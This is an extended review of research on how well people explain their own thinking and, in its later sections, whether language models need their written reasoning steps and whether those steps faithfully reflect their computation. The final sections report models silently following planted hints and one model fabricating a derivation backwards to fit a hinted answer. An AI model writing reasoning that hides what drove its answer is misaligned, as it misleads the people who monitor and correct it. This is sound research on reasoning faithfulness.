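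Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know a good deal about what is in their minds, including what they are attending to and often the intermediate results of their thinking. A psychology professor who solved Maier's puzzle reported picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson accept that he had this image and that it may have helped him, but deny that it was the process by which he solved the puzzle. They also describe an acquaintance who remembered his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's surname. In their view, he had reported an intermediate result but still didn't know how the surname had come to him.

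A person multiplying in her head needs several intermediate results to reach the answer. If she reports saying "fourteen hundred and ten" and then "two hundred and eighty-two", she may have correctly reported two of the steps, even though she hasn't explained how her brain produced either number.

People can sometimes also report what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson cite studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers were at least partly right about how much weight they gave to different kinds of information. They attribute this to training, since a stockbroker can repeat the rules she was taught without introspecting. More recently, Adam Morris and colleagues found that people can know quite accurately how they weigh the attributes of different options when choosing. Ordinary shoppers have no professional rules to repeat, but to show introspection by Nisbett and Wilson's standard,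 they would still have to describe their choices more accurately than an informed outsider could.

### Defending the wrong face

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when people give reasons that can't be right. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons for the choice. On three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

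Participants objected at the time in 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. They noticed at most 26% of the swaps, counting everything they said then or in an interview afterwards. Swaps between faces that looked very different were no easier to catch. The same research group later switched samples in taste and smell tests, and people caught no more than a third of the switches.

When photographs were secretly swapped, people's reasons for choosing a face they had not picked were about as long, detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for real choices. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness, and they suggest that on a radical reading it also casts doubt on people's explanations of their real choices. But a few people described the face they had originally picked. One was holding a picture of a solemn woman and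 gave her smile as the reason, which seems to be the real reason for the original choice.

The more basic problem is that people may notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version in which 41 people chose between photographs and the program swapped eight of their choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps during the task. When they were later told about the swaps and shown all the pairs, they picked out 84% of the swapped ones and rarely picked pairs that hadn't been swapped. Their pupils had also widened more on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, even when they hadn't reported the swap.

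Ten people never mentioned a swap during the experiment. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen. They were playing along rather than confabulating, since confabulation has to be sincere.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews had ruled out that his participants were just afraid to speak up. The newer experiment doesn't prove him wrong, because it made the swaps easier to notice by including more of them and showing each picture for five seconds before participants had to explain their choice. A second experiment used women's faces, which were closer to the original materials, and also found that participants noticed swaps without reporting them. Choice blindness probably does happen, but the number of participants who say nothing is a poor measure of how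 often.

If someone is handed a photograph they didn't choose and explains why they chose it, even a completely sincere explanation is weak evidence about the original choice. They might have thought "she has a kind smile", chosen the original photograph for that reason, and forgotten the reason by the time they were handed the wrong picture. The false explanation would then result from a poor memory of the choice, or from the new picture overriding that memory.

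### A shovel for the chicken shed

Brain surgery has provided an even clearer case of a false explanation. Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibers that connects the two halves of the brain. In most of these patients, only the left half can produce speech, and it doesn't receive the visual information that reaches the right half.

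The neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left half of a patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half. When the patient chose matching pictures, his right hand, which the left half controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. Asked why, he began, "Oh, that's simple," and said that the claw went with the chicken, according to *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*. He said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed, Gazzaniga reports in Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998).

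LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, describe a similar case in which only the right half of a patient's brain received the instruction to stand up. The patient stood and said he needed to stretch.

Gazzaniga concludes that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter", which constantly looks for explanations and invents them when it has to. The experimenters knew why the patient had pointed to the shovel, and they knew that the half of his brain that produced speech had no access to that reason. They could therefore tell that his explanation was invented without comparing groups or wondering whether he was being polite.

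But the same setup limits what we can conclude about inner speech. The patient's explanation was false because the surgery had cut off the information he needed, and most people's brains are intact. The experiment also didn't show whether he had used any sentences to choose the shovel, so it gave no example of a sentence that seemed to guide a decision but had no effect on it. His explanation of the chicken, which the speaking half of his brain had chosen, was good, although he could also have worked it out by looking at the pictures.

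P.S., the boy who pointed to the shovel, was an unusual patient. In most people who have had this surgery, the right half of the brain has almost no language. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, found that P.S.'s right half could understand language and spell out answers with Scrabble letters, so it may have had words for the snow and the shovel that his speaking half had no access to. When the researchers asked his right half what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", but he said aloud that he wanted to be a draftsman. They warn that he was a special case, but his answers show that a spoken answer can leave out another answer that is already in the brain in words.

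Gazzaniga also describes an experiment that suggests the search for explanations can affect what people do. People guess where a light will appear next on a screen. It appears at the top 80% of the time, in random order, so they could be right 80% of the time by always choosing the top, as rats tend to do. Instead they look for a pattern and act on false theories about the order, so they are right only 68% of the time. Nobody has shown that they use sentences to look for the pattern.

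### Talking while thinking

All these experiments asked people about something they had already done. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that researchers can learn more by having people think aloud, saying whatever comes to mind as they work on a problem without trying to explain it. A person doing a sum says "forty-seven times thirty, fourteen hundred and ten", as she might have said silently anyway. If the experimenter also asks why she started with the tens, she has to stop and come up with a reason, which may change how she does the rest. Vygotsky made a similar distinction between inner speech and speech meant for other people.

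Ericsson and Simon predicted that asking people to describe or explain their thinking could change their performance, but that asking them to think aloud would not. A later meta-analysis of 94 comparisons, with nearly 3,500 participants, supported them. It found a correlation of −0.03 between thinking aloud and performance, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This is encouraging for researchers who study reasoning by having people think aloud, but we can't use it to determine whether the words play any part in the reasoning. Saying the words aloud should make little difference if people were already reasoning in silent sentences, or if the sentences are a commentary that doesn't interfere with reasoning that happens elsewhere.

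In some exceptions, thinking aloud does change how well people perform. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes*, found that it improved older adults' scores on Raven's Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. Talking may have made them put a vague impression into words, or it may just have kept them paying attention. Researchers also suspect that talking interferes with insight problems, like Maier's cords, where a solution seems to arrive all at once. If so, putting thoughts into words can help or hurt thinking, at least when a person would not have used words anyway.

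What people say while thinking aloud can also match how well they perform. In two studies with 201 participants, people thought aloud while answering trick questions that invite a quick, wrong answer. Most of those who answered correctly showed signs of stopping to reflect, and most who fell for the trick didn't. Talking didn't affect their scores. The words evidently contained information about the reasoning, though we can't say the same of the shoppers' remarks about stockings. But an accurate report of the reasoning would contain that information too, so this doesn't prove that the words were part of the reflection.

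People's accounts of their reasoning seem to become less accurate after even a short wait. When researchers compared methods across several tasks, people who gave their accounts afterwards forgot or invented a substantial amount in every task. A person's words during a calculation may therefore be informative even if she can't describe it properly five minutes later.

### What Hurlburt's beepers can show

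Hurlburt's method of sampling experience falls between thinking aloud and explaining afterwards. His volunteers were interrupted by a beeper, and didn't have to talk as they thought or say why they thought anything. Nisbett and Wilson had said that their own studies couldn't rule out accurate reports by people who were interrupted in the middle of a process, coached and told to pay close attention. Hurlburt's method includes the interruption, but it doesn't test whether people know what caused their thoughts.

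The volunteers reported inner speech in anywhere from 7% to 80% of their samples, and some of that spread could come from how people describe their experience. One person might call a half-formed phrase inner speech, and another might call it having an idea. But differences in description probably don't explain all of the spread, because people who say they have little inner speech also do worse on tests of verbal memory and rhyming.

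Reports of thoughts without words or images, which Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking, are more disputed. Suppose someone is wondering whether she locked the back door when the beep sounds. She is sure she was wondering about the lock and not the window, but she doesn't remember any words or images in the thought.

If her report is accurate, people sometimes think consciously without words. Carruthers thinks that such people interpret themselves too quickly to notice, but the experiments on stockings and faces give him little support, because she is only reporting what she was wondering about a moment earlier. She could still be right about what she was wondering and wrong that no words were involved, since it is easy to miss a word or two that passed quickly.

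There may also have been words she couldn't notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether all inner speech is available to introspection. Gauker would say that she was thinking in silent English words, and Vicente and his colleagues would say that she had started a sentence and stopped early. We can't use her report to decide between these accounts and the view that she was thinking in Mentalese, since she would have the same experience on all of them.

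The reports are therefore decent evidence that people can think without hearing an inner voice, but poor evidence about what form their thoughts take. They also don't show that the voice plays no part in thinking when it is present. Someone who wonders about the back door without words may still need the words "fourteen hundred and ten" when she multiplies.

### What would show that the sentences are idle

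The sentences people used while reasoning may have made a difference even if they later explain their reasoning incorrectly, just as a cook may have followed a recipe she now misremembers. To show that a person's inner sentences had no effect, researchers would first have to find out what they were, by having the person think aloud or by interrupting them. Then they would have to remove or change a sentence without changing whatever had produced it, and find that the person still took the same next step.

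Verbal interference is the closest experimenters can come to this in people, but it disrupts more than words. A better experiment might combine it with sampling. If people who report counting in words do no worse while repeating speech than people who report counting in some other way, the reported words probably contributed little to the counting.

Timing could also provide evidence. Suppose a brain recording showed that the woman had 1,410 in mind, and had started using it in the next step, before she said "fourteen hundred and ten". Those words could not have given her the number for that step, though repeating them might still have kept it available for later.

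For exact counting, the existing evidence suggests that words are part of the thinking, because English speakers lost count of the spools when they couldn't use number words. A sentence like "I can't face that; I won't go" is more likely to play no part in the decision. The woman deciding about the party may have made up her mind when she remembered Henry, before she said it.

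## Whether language models need their written steps to compute an answer

A language model that has written "47 × 30 = 1,410" can use the number later, much as a person can keep it in mind by repeating it. To test whether the model needs the written step, researchers can delete the text, replace it with dots, or train another model to answer without writing any steps. These tests are far more direct than any they can run on a person.

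People who say that a model needs its chain of thought may mean only that it needs more computation than it can do before its first word. They may also mean that it has to do this computation by writing tokens, or that it has to use those tokens with their ordinary English meaning. A model could need the extra computation without having to write tokens to do it, or it could need tokens that no reader would understand.

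### Why the number of layers matters

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which are neural networks with a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates the numbers that represent each token, using what the layer below produced for that token and the ones before it. A longer prompt gives each layer more to work on at once, but it doesn't add layers. A calculation step that needs the result of another has to happen in a higher layer, so a model with 40 layers can do only about 40 such steps in a row before it outputs a token.

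This limit holds even though the model stores activations for earlier tokens. Layer 10 can use what layer 9 computed for an earlier token, but layer 1 can't use what layer 40 computed. In an ordinary transformer, a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only as a token added to the text. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the result to zero.

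Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone swaps two of them at a time:

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 and 5 | B E A D C |
| 1 and 4 | D E A B C |

If a model writes the order of the letters after each swap, each step only requires finding the latest order and exchanging two letters. A thousand swaps take a thousand of these steps, but the steps don't get much harder.

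A model that has to answer immediately can't go through the swaps one by one if there are more swaps than layers. But it could combine the first two swaps into a single rearrangement while also combining the third and fourth, and so on, and then combine the results in pairs. Eight swaps take three rounds of this and a thousand take ten. A large model has enough layers for ten rounds, but a long enough list would need more rounds than its layers can carry out. For four cups, a cleverer method needs only a fixed number of rounds, however many swaps there are. Nobody has found such a method for five cups, and most theorists believe that none exists.

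Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of this problem. Without written steps, the models' accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one of five positions. Models that wrote the intermediate orders solved it. To check whether the written steps had only given the models more to learn from, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate orders, but didn't let them write the orders and read them back. Those models still couldn't solve the problem well.

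*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar problem, built from the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Small models got every answer right when they wrote the running result, even with 128 rearrangements in a row. When the researchers replaced the running result with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing.

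Those models might have failed only because they had never been trained to answer without written steps, so he and his colleagues also trained models to answer directly. Models with more layers could keep track of more rearrangements, but every model had a limit: about 8 with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight.

### What theorists have proved

Theorists sort problems into complexity classes by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input. Of the five classes relevant here, the first three concern circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The number of gates in these circuits may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

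| Class | What it takes to solve the problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | A circuit with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates | Adding two numbers |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus gates that detect whether most of their inputs are 1 | Multiplying two numbers |
| NC¹ | A circuit of two-input gates whose layers increase with the logarithm of the input length | Tracking five cups |
| L | A program whose working memory grows with the logarithm of the input length | Finding out whether two-way roads connect two towns |
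| P | A program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length | Solving systems of linear equations |

Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers without writing steps can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found that the computational power added by written steps depends on how many the model may write.

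If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model can't solve problems outside L, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no specific problem that such a short chain would help with. If the model can write about as many steps as there are tokens in the input, it can imitate any machine that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Five cups are such a machine, and their 120 possible orders are its states. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

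These results follow from a more general one. A transformer that writes t(n) steps on an input of length n can do anything that a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can do in t(n) steps. A Turing machine can also do anything that such a transformer can, taking roughly t(n)² + n² steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows slowly with the length of the text. To prove what transformers can do, they also idealize how the network attends to earlier tokens and slightly generalize how it rescales its activations. Their proofs of what transformers can't do hold without these two changes.

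Li and colleagues assume, more realistically, that the network stores every number with a fixed number of bits and rounds after each operation. Under this assumption, a transformer that answers immediately is limited to AC⁰, so for long enough inputs it can't tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. With T written steps, a transformer can compute whatever a circuit with T gates can, because it can work out one gate at a time and write down the result. A logarithmic number of steps still doesn't get it beyond AC⁰, because there are so few possible chains of that length that a circuit could try them all at once.

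Both papers show that suitable transformers exist, but they don't show that training will produce them, and Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length. The limits also apply as inputs grow without bound, so they don't rule out a model with enough layers to handle every list of swaps that anyone will actually give it.

Multiplication is in TC⁰, so these theorems give no reason to think a model has to write 1,410 when computing 47 × 36. A particular model might still get the product wrong if it skips that step, because it never learned a method that fits into its layers.

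### The unproved assumption

Nobody had proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different when these papers appeared. If the two classes are the same, a fixed number of layers could be enough to track five cups through any number of swaps, and the claim that a transformer has to write something down would fail for this problem, at least under Merrill and Sabharwal's assumption about precision. With fixed precision, the claim doesn't depend on a conjecture, because theorists have proved that tracking five cups is not in AC⁰.

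He and colleagues still listed the question of whether TC⁰ equals NC¹ as open in September 2026. AI systems have since proved many theorems in complexity theory. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, including a proof of the unique games conjecture and a proof that random choices don't help programs with logarithmic memory. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, notes that none of these results brings mathematicians closer to settling whether P equals NP.

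In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, a version of that question for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a later post on the same blog, the proof doesn't give a technique for separating the traditional classes. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) went from 95% to 96% confident that P and NP differ.

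Two researchers also noticed a possible proof in an OpenAI preprint from November. It would show that a circuit that checks a list for duplicates needs slightly more gates than any fixed multiple of the list's length. Independent specialists still have to verify it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. But circuits in TC⁰ and NC¹ can have far more gates than that, so even a correct proof wouldn't show that the two classes differ. The five-cup claim therefore still seems to depend on an unproved assumption.

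Whether a method with a fixed number of layers exists for five cups matters less in practice than it sounds. He and colleagues also tested a different set of 60 operations, for which theorists know such a method. Their direct-answer models didn't learn it and got only about a quarter of the longest problems right. Even if someone discovers a method for five cups, a trained model may still need its written steps.

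### Dots instead of words

Written steps give a model both information and time to compute. To separate the two, researchers can have the model write meaningless text, such as a row of dots, before it answers. Li and colleagues mention an early experiment in which a model did no better with dots than when it answered immediately.

But dots can help a model that has learned to use them. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers on problems such as checking whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. With dots before the answer, the models solved problems they couldn't solve without them. This required quite specialized training.

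Each dot gives the network another set of activations to compute with, so it can independently check different combinations of numbers at different dots. He and colleagues say that filler tokens add width but not depth, since the dots are the same whatever the network has computed. The dots can help with a search that the network can split up, but they don't let the network track a long series of swaps.

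He and colleagues proved a general form of this. If a model's chain is replaced with any text that doesn't depend on the chain's contents and that a fixed number of layers could produce, the model can do no better than the best circuit with a fixed number of layers, regardless of how the model was trained.

The prediction fits larger models too. The researchers gave Qwen3 models the rearrangement problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object. When the largest model could use its full chain of thought, it was right 62% of the time with four rotations and 29% with eight. When filler of the same length replaced the chain, no model was right more than 3% of the time. The decline from 62% to 29% also shows that writing out steps doesn't guarantee a model will get them right.

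### Steps that are wrong or irrelevant

The dots show that extra computation can help without extra information. In other experiments, cited by Li and colleagues, wrong reasoning steps in a prompt's examples still improved a model's answers. This is only weak evidence that the content of the steps doesn't matter, because the model may have learned from the examples to write out steps and then written good ones of its own.

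Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues went further in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) by corrupting the training data. They trained transformers to solve mazes by first writing out the trace of a search algorithm and then the path. Models trained on correct traces sometimes found the right path after writing an invalid trace. Models trained on mazes paired with traces from other mazes did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and in some cases better.

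These models didn't need the trace's apparent meaning, which is strong evidence against assuming that a trace works because it describes a sensible search. But if the irrelevant traces contained no information about the maze, they were a kind of filler, and the theorem by He and colleagues implies that the models solved the mazes with what a fixed number of layers can compute. The experiment doesn't show whether meaningless text would be enough for a calculation that needs more than a fixed number of layers.

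In the cups example, the written tokens have to encode the order of the cups, but they don't have to do so through their usual English meanings. A model could write "Tuesday" whenever the order was B A C D E and "soup" whenever it was B E C D A. As long as the next step used each word consistently, the calculation would work just as well, although a reader would see only nonsense. He and colleagues state that their theorems don't require a chain that humans can read.

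### Passing on activations

If written steps only carry a model's results from its last layer back to its first, the model could feed back the activations themselves and write no steps. Researchers call this latent reasoning. The best-known early design, Coconut, starts with a model that writes out its steps and gradually replaces them during training with activations, which the model takes as its next input. CODI instead trains a model to reproduce in its activations what a model that writes its steps has computed.

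*Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods against written steps and against its own design, PLaT. The table gives the percentage of grade-school word problems each method got right at the first attempt, using three underlying models.

| Method | GPT-2 | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 35.3 | 50.0 | 58.9 |
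| Coconut | 32.9 | 27.5 | 28.4 |
| CODI | 40.2 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| PLaT | 18.4 | 36.2 | 39.9 |

(Parameters are the adjustable settings of a network, and their number is a rough measure of its size.)

CODI did better than written steps on the two smaller models and almost as well on the largest. It also needed far fewer runs of the network, about 6 per question on GPT-2 compared with about 26 for written steps. This is good evidence that a model can do several steps of arithmetic without writing any of them.

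But CODI lost its advantage on the largest model, which got 19% of problems with harder numbers right with written steps and 13% with CODI. Coconut and CODI also use a fixed number of latent steps here. By He and colleagues' argument, this imposes the same kind of limit as a fixed number of layers. To track the cups, a model would need the number of latent steps to grow with the number of swaps, although each step could carry much more information than a token does.

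PLaT comes close to the communicative conception, on which language only expresses thinking done in another medium. One network, the planner, produces a series of activations, and a second network turns them into text. The text never goes back to the planner, so it can't help with the planning. Wang and colleagues cite the research on people with aphasia as an inspiration. Their results show that a system with this structure can solve some problems, though so far less reliably than the same model does with written steps. They don't show how people think.

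All these latent methods train models on written solutions. A model may therefore need text to learn a skill that it later uses without text, as children may need language to learn abilities that adults use without it.

We can't infer what the leading models do from results on small ones. The open reasoning models that He and colleagues tested still write out long chains of reasoning and depend on them. The developers of the strongest closed models publish few details of their designs, so outsiders can't check whether some of the reasoning now happens in a latent loop between the written words. Judging by the experiments of Wang and colleagues, those developers have little reason to abandon text for the sake of accuracy, though they might do so for speed.

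### Removing parts of the chain

He and colleagues also edited the chains of thought that open reasoning models wrote for competition mathematics problems. When they replaced the whole chain with filler and made the models answer at once, four models' accuracy on a set of 500 problems fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, though the models still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems. On the harder 2024 AIME, an exam for American high-school students, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points.

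The losses show only what these particular models need, because nobody knows how well a transformer with a fixed number of layers could do on these problems. They also don't show which parts of the chain mattered. When the researchers kept the first half of Qwen3-32B's chains on the 2024 exam, the model got 33% of the problems right, and the correct answer already appeared in 38% of those halves. The model may often have just copied an answer it had already written.

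Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain of thought hardly changed accuracy, while shuffling its individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the whole chain. Sentence order could still matter when the chain is being written, because later steps in a calculation depend on earlier ones. Once the chain is finished, the model may only need to find the sentence that contains the answer.

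A better test changes a sentence before the model has finished reasoning. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) had a model continue many times from the same point, either with a given sentence or with one that meant something different, and compared the final answers. They also stopped the network from attending to a sentence and measured how this changed the rest of the chain. A few sentences had a much larger effect than the others, often those in which the model made a plan or reconsidered something. A large effect doesn't always mean that a sentence stored an intermediate result, because choosing a plan can redirect everything that follows.

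Such a result is easier to find in arithmetic. In a sum such as 58 + 67, the tens column depends on the 1 carried from 8 + 7. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied written carries in three successive versions of Olmo 3, a model whose developers have released the intermediate stages of its training. Only the last version did reliably better when it wrote out its steps, by about 6 percentage points. That version had been trained on problems whose answers a program could check.

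Dalton then gave each version chains written by the others. All three did best with chains from the last version, and all three did about equally well with any given chain. The last stage of training had therefore improved the model's chains more than its ability to use them. But the versions may have copied answers from the better chains instead of calculating with them.

To test whether the model used its written carries, Dalton blocked its attention to a line that used a carry, such as "the hundreds place is 2 + 4 + 1", while it wrote the rest of its solution. This did little more damage than blocking a random line. But the line before the carry line often stated the same carry. When Dalton blocked both, the last version of the model got the relevant digit wrong significantly more often than when Dalton blocked two random lines. An experimenter who blocked only one line might have concluded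 that the model didn't use the written carry.

The result is only suggestive, because blocking the two lines also disturbed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing. Dalton could also detect carries in the model's activations, but changing the activations that seemed to represent a carry almost never changed the answer in the right way. The model may represent carries in a more complicated form, or Dalton may have changed the wrong activations.

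Addition is in AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, so a transformer could in principle add long numbers without writing any carries. But the last version of Olmo seems to rely on written carries.

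## Whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal computation

A model can depend on its written steps and still give a misleading account of how it reached its answer. Suppose a user asks a model for 47 × 36 and adds that a professor thinks the answer is 1,682. The model might make an error in its written multiplication, arrive at 1,682, and never mention the professor. A reader would conclude that the error caused the wrong answer, even if the model would have answered correctly without the professor's remark. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the extent that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

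### Planted hints

Most tests of faithfulness use hints like the remark about the professor. Researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint, then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint in the cases where it changed the answer.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and three colleagues ran an early test of whether the written reasoning of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 matched their internal computation. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Turpin's team reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always in the same place, such as B. The models then often chose B even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their chains of thought gave detailed reasons for choosing B and never mentioned the pattern.

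Developers hadn't yet trained those models to reason at length. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained this way mention hints significantly more often but still omit many. Later in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

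*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer suggested by a written hint. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then classified the chain of thought in each case by whether it mentioned relying on the hint.

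| What the hint said | Chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags around the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

(The sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to position A, and it rarely changed anything.)

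The rates also ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with Qwen3.5-27B at 68% and GPT-OSS-120B at 85%. Larger models were not reliably better.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in this experiment and 39% in the 2025 one. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the judge applied a broader definition, and that the model itself may have changed. Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 68% to 99% when Young used a different procedure that looked for keywords first. Young also compared single runs with and without each hint, so some changes in answer may have been unrelated to the hint. The evidence shows that models often leave out something that changed their answer, but it doesn't establish a reliable rate.

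A model may also mention a hint without stating that it will follow it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, therefore checked whether models stated that they would tailor their answers. They gave 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with signs of the user's political views. All 15 models stated this intention more often when the prompt described the user's views than when they had to infer those views from emails or browsing history.

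The models also stated the hint more often when it was in the user's message than when a software tool had returned it, although the wording was identical. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. So the models don't omit hints only because the hints are too subtle to put into words.

### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers who add a hint to a prompt know one cause of the model's answer, and they can also look for causes inside the network. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by following how its internal features (patterns of activation that seem to stand for something) affected one another. Several paths worked in parallel. According to Barez and colleagues, some were like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, while others calculated more exactly. But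 when Lindsey's team asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

The model had presumably learned to describe addition from people's descriptions of it, and to add in some other way. It explained its answer after giving it, just as the shoppers explained their choice of stockings after choosing, so its explanation provides little evidence about the steps a model writes while it is still working.

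In another of Lindsey's cases, the model wrote the steps before the answer. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that included the value 0.8 and ended at 4. Tracing showed that it had worked backwards, producing 0.8 because that would lead to 4. This is much worse than failing to mention the hint, because the text presents 0.8 as calculated when the model had chosen it to fit the answer.

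### What a missing hint proves

Barez and colleagues argue from such cases that a chain of thought does not by itself explain what a model did. They want a faithful chain to meet four conditions. Its steps should matter to the answer, the answer should depend on the reasoning and not on some hidden cause, the text should include all the critical causes, and the reasoning should be sound. They rightly waver on the last condition, because a model that reasons badly and writes that reasoning down has given a faithful account.

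Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied to an earlier version of that argument in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They think that tests with hints don't distinguish false accounts from incomplete ones. A network does a huge number of calculations at once, so a few sentences have to leave most of them out. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the professor might still report the rest of the reasoning correctly.

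They offer several kinds of evidence, mostly from small models. In one test, they took reasoning chains in which the model had followed a hint without mentioning it and replaced each chain with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so those chains had some influence on the answers.

In another test, the researchers had the models answer each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one chain of thought in a given number of tries would mention the hint. For one model given the professor hint, that chance was nearly 90% with 16 tries. The researchers take this to show that the model can report the hint but often doesn't have room to.

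That reading is generous. More tries raise the chance of at least one mention whatever the reason for the omissions. If each try had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 tries would give an 89% chance of at least one mention, but someone who read a single chain would still find no mention 87% of the time. Chen's finding that the chains that omitted the hint were longer also counts against the explanation that they lacked room to mention it. For hints hidden in tags or in marks beside the answers, extra tries hardly increased the small models' chance of a mention.

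Zaman and Srivastava's best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which one thing affects another. A hint can affect the answer directly, because the model still has the prompt available when it answers, or indirectly, by changing the chain of thought, which then changes the answer. They separated these routes by mixing prompts and chains of thought. The table shows three of the combinations, with invented figures.

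| Prompt | Chain of thought | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 30% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint, but not mentioning it | 50% |

Adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the old chain raises the probability of the hinted answer by 20 percentage points, which is the direct effect. Keeping the old prompt but swapping in the new chain raises it by 40 points, which is the indirect effect. If p(x, c) is the probability of the hinted answer given prompt x and chain c, x′ is the prompt with the hint added, and c′ is the chain the model writes when given x′, then the direct effect is the average of p(x′, c) − p(x, c) and the indirect effect is the average of p(x, c′) − p(x, c). In the last row of the table, neither the prompt nor the chain contains the hint, so any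 increase must come from how the hint changed the chain.

For the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions, though it was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the direct effect. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when tags revealed the answer, and smaller when black squares marked it. The chains also worked partly by making the other answers less likely. But in Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, chains written under the influence of the tags made the hinted answer slightly less likely, which is hard to explain on either side's view.

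This is good reason to think that a chain that omits the hint need not be an afterthought, but it gives little reason to think that the chain explains the answer. If the professor's remark leads a model to write a one-sided argument for B, reading that argument back will push the model toward B, but a person reading it won't learn that a professor was involved. Similarly, the made-up 0.8 in the trigonometry case may well have helped the model arrive at 4.

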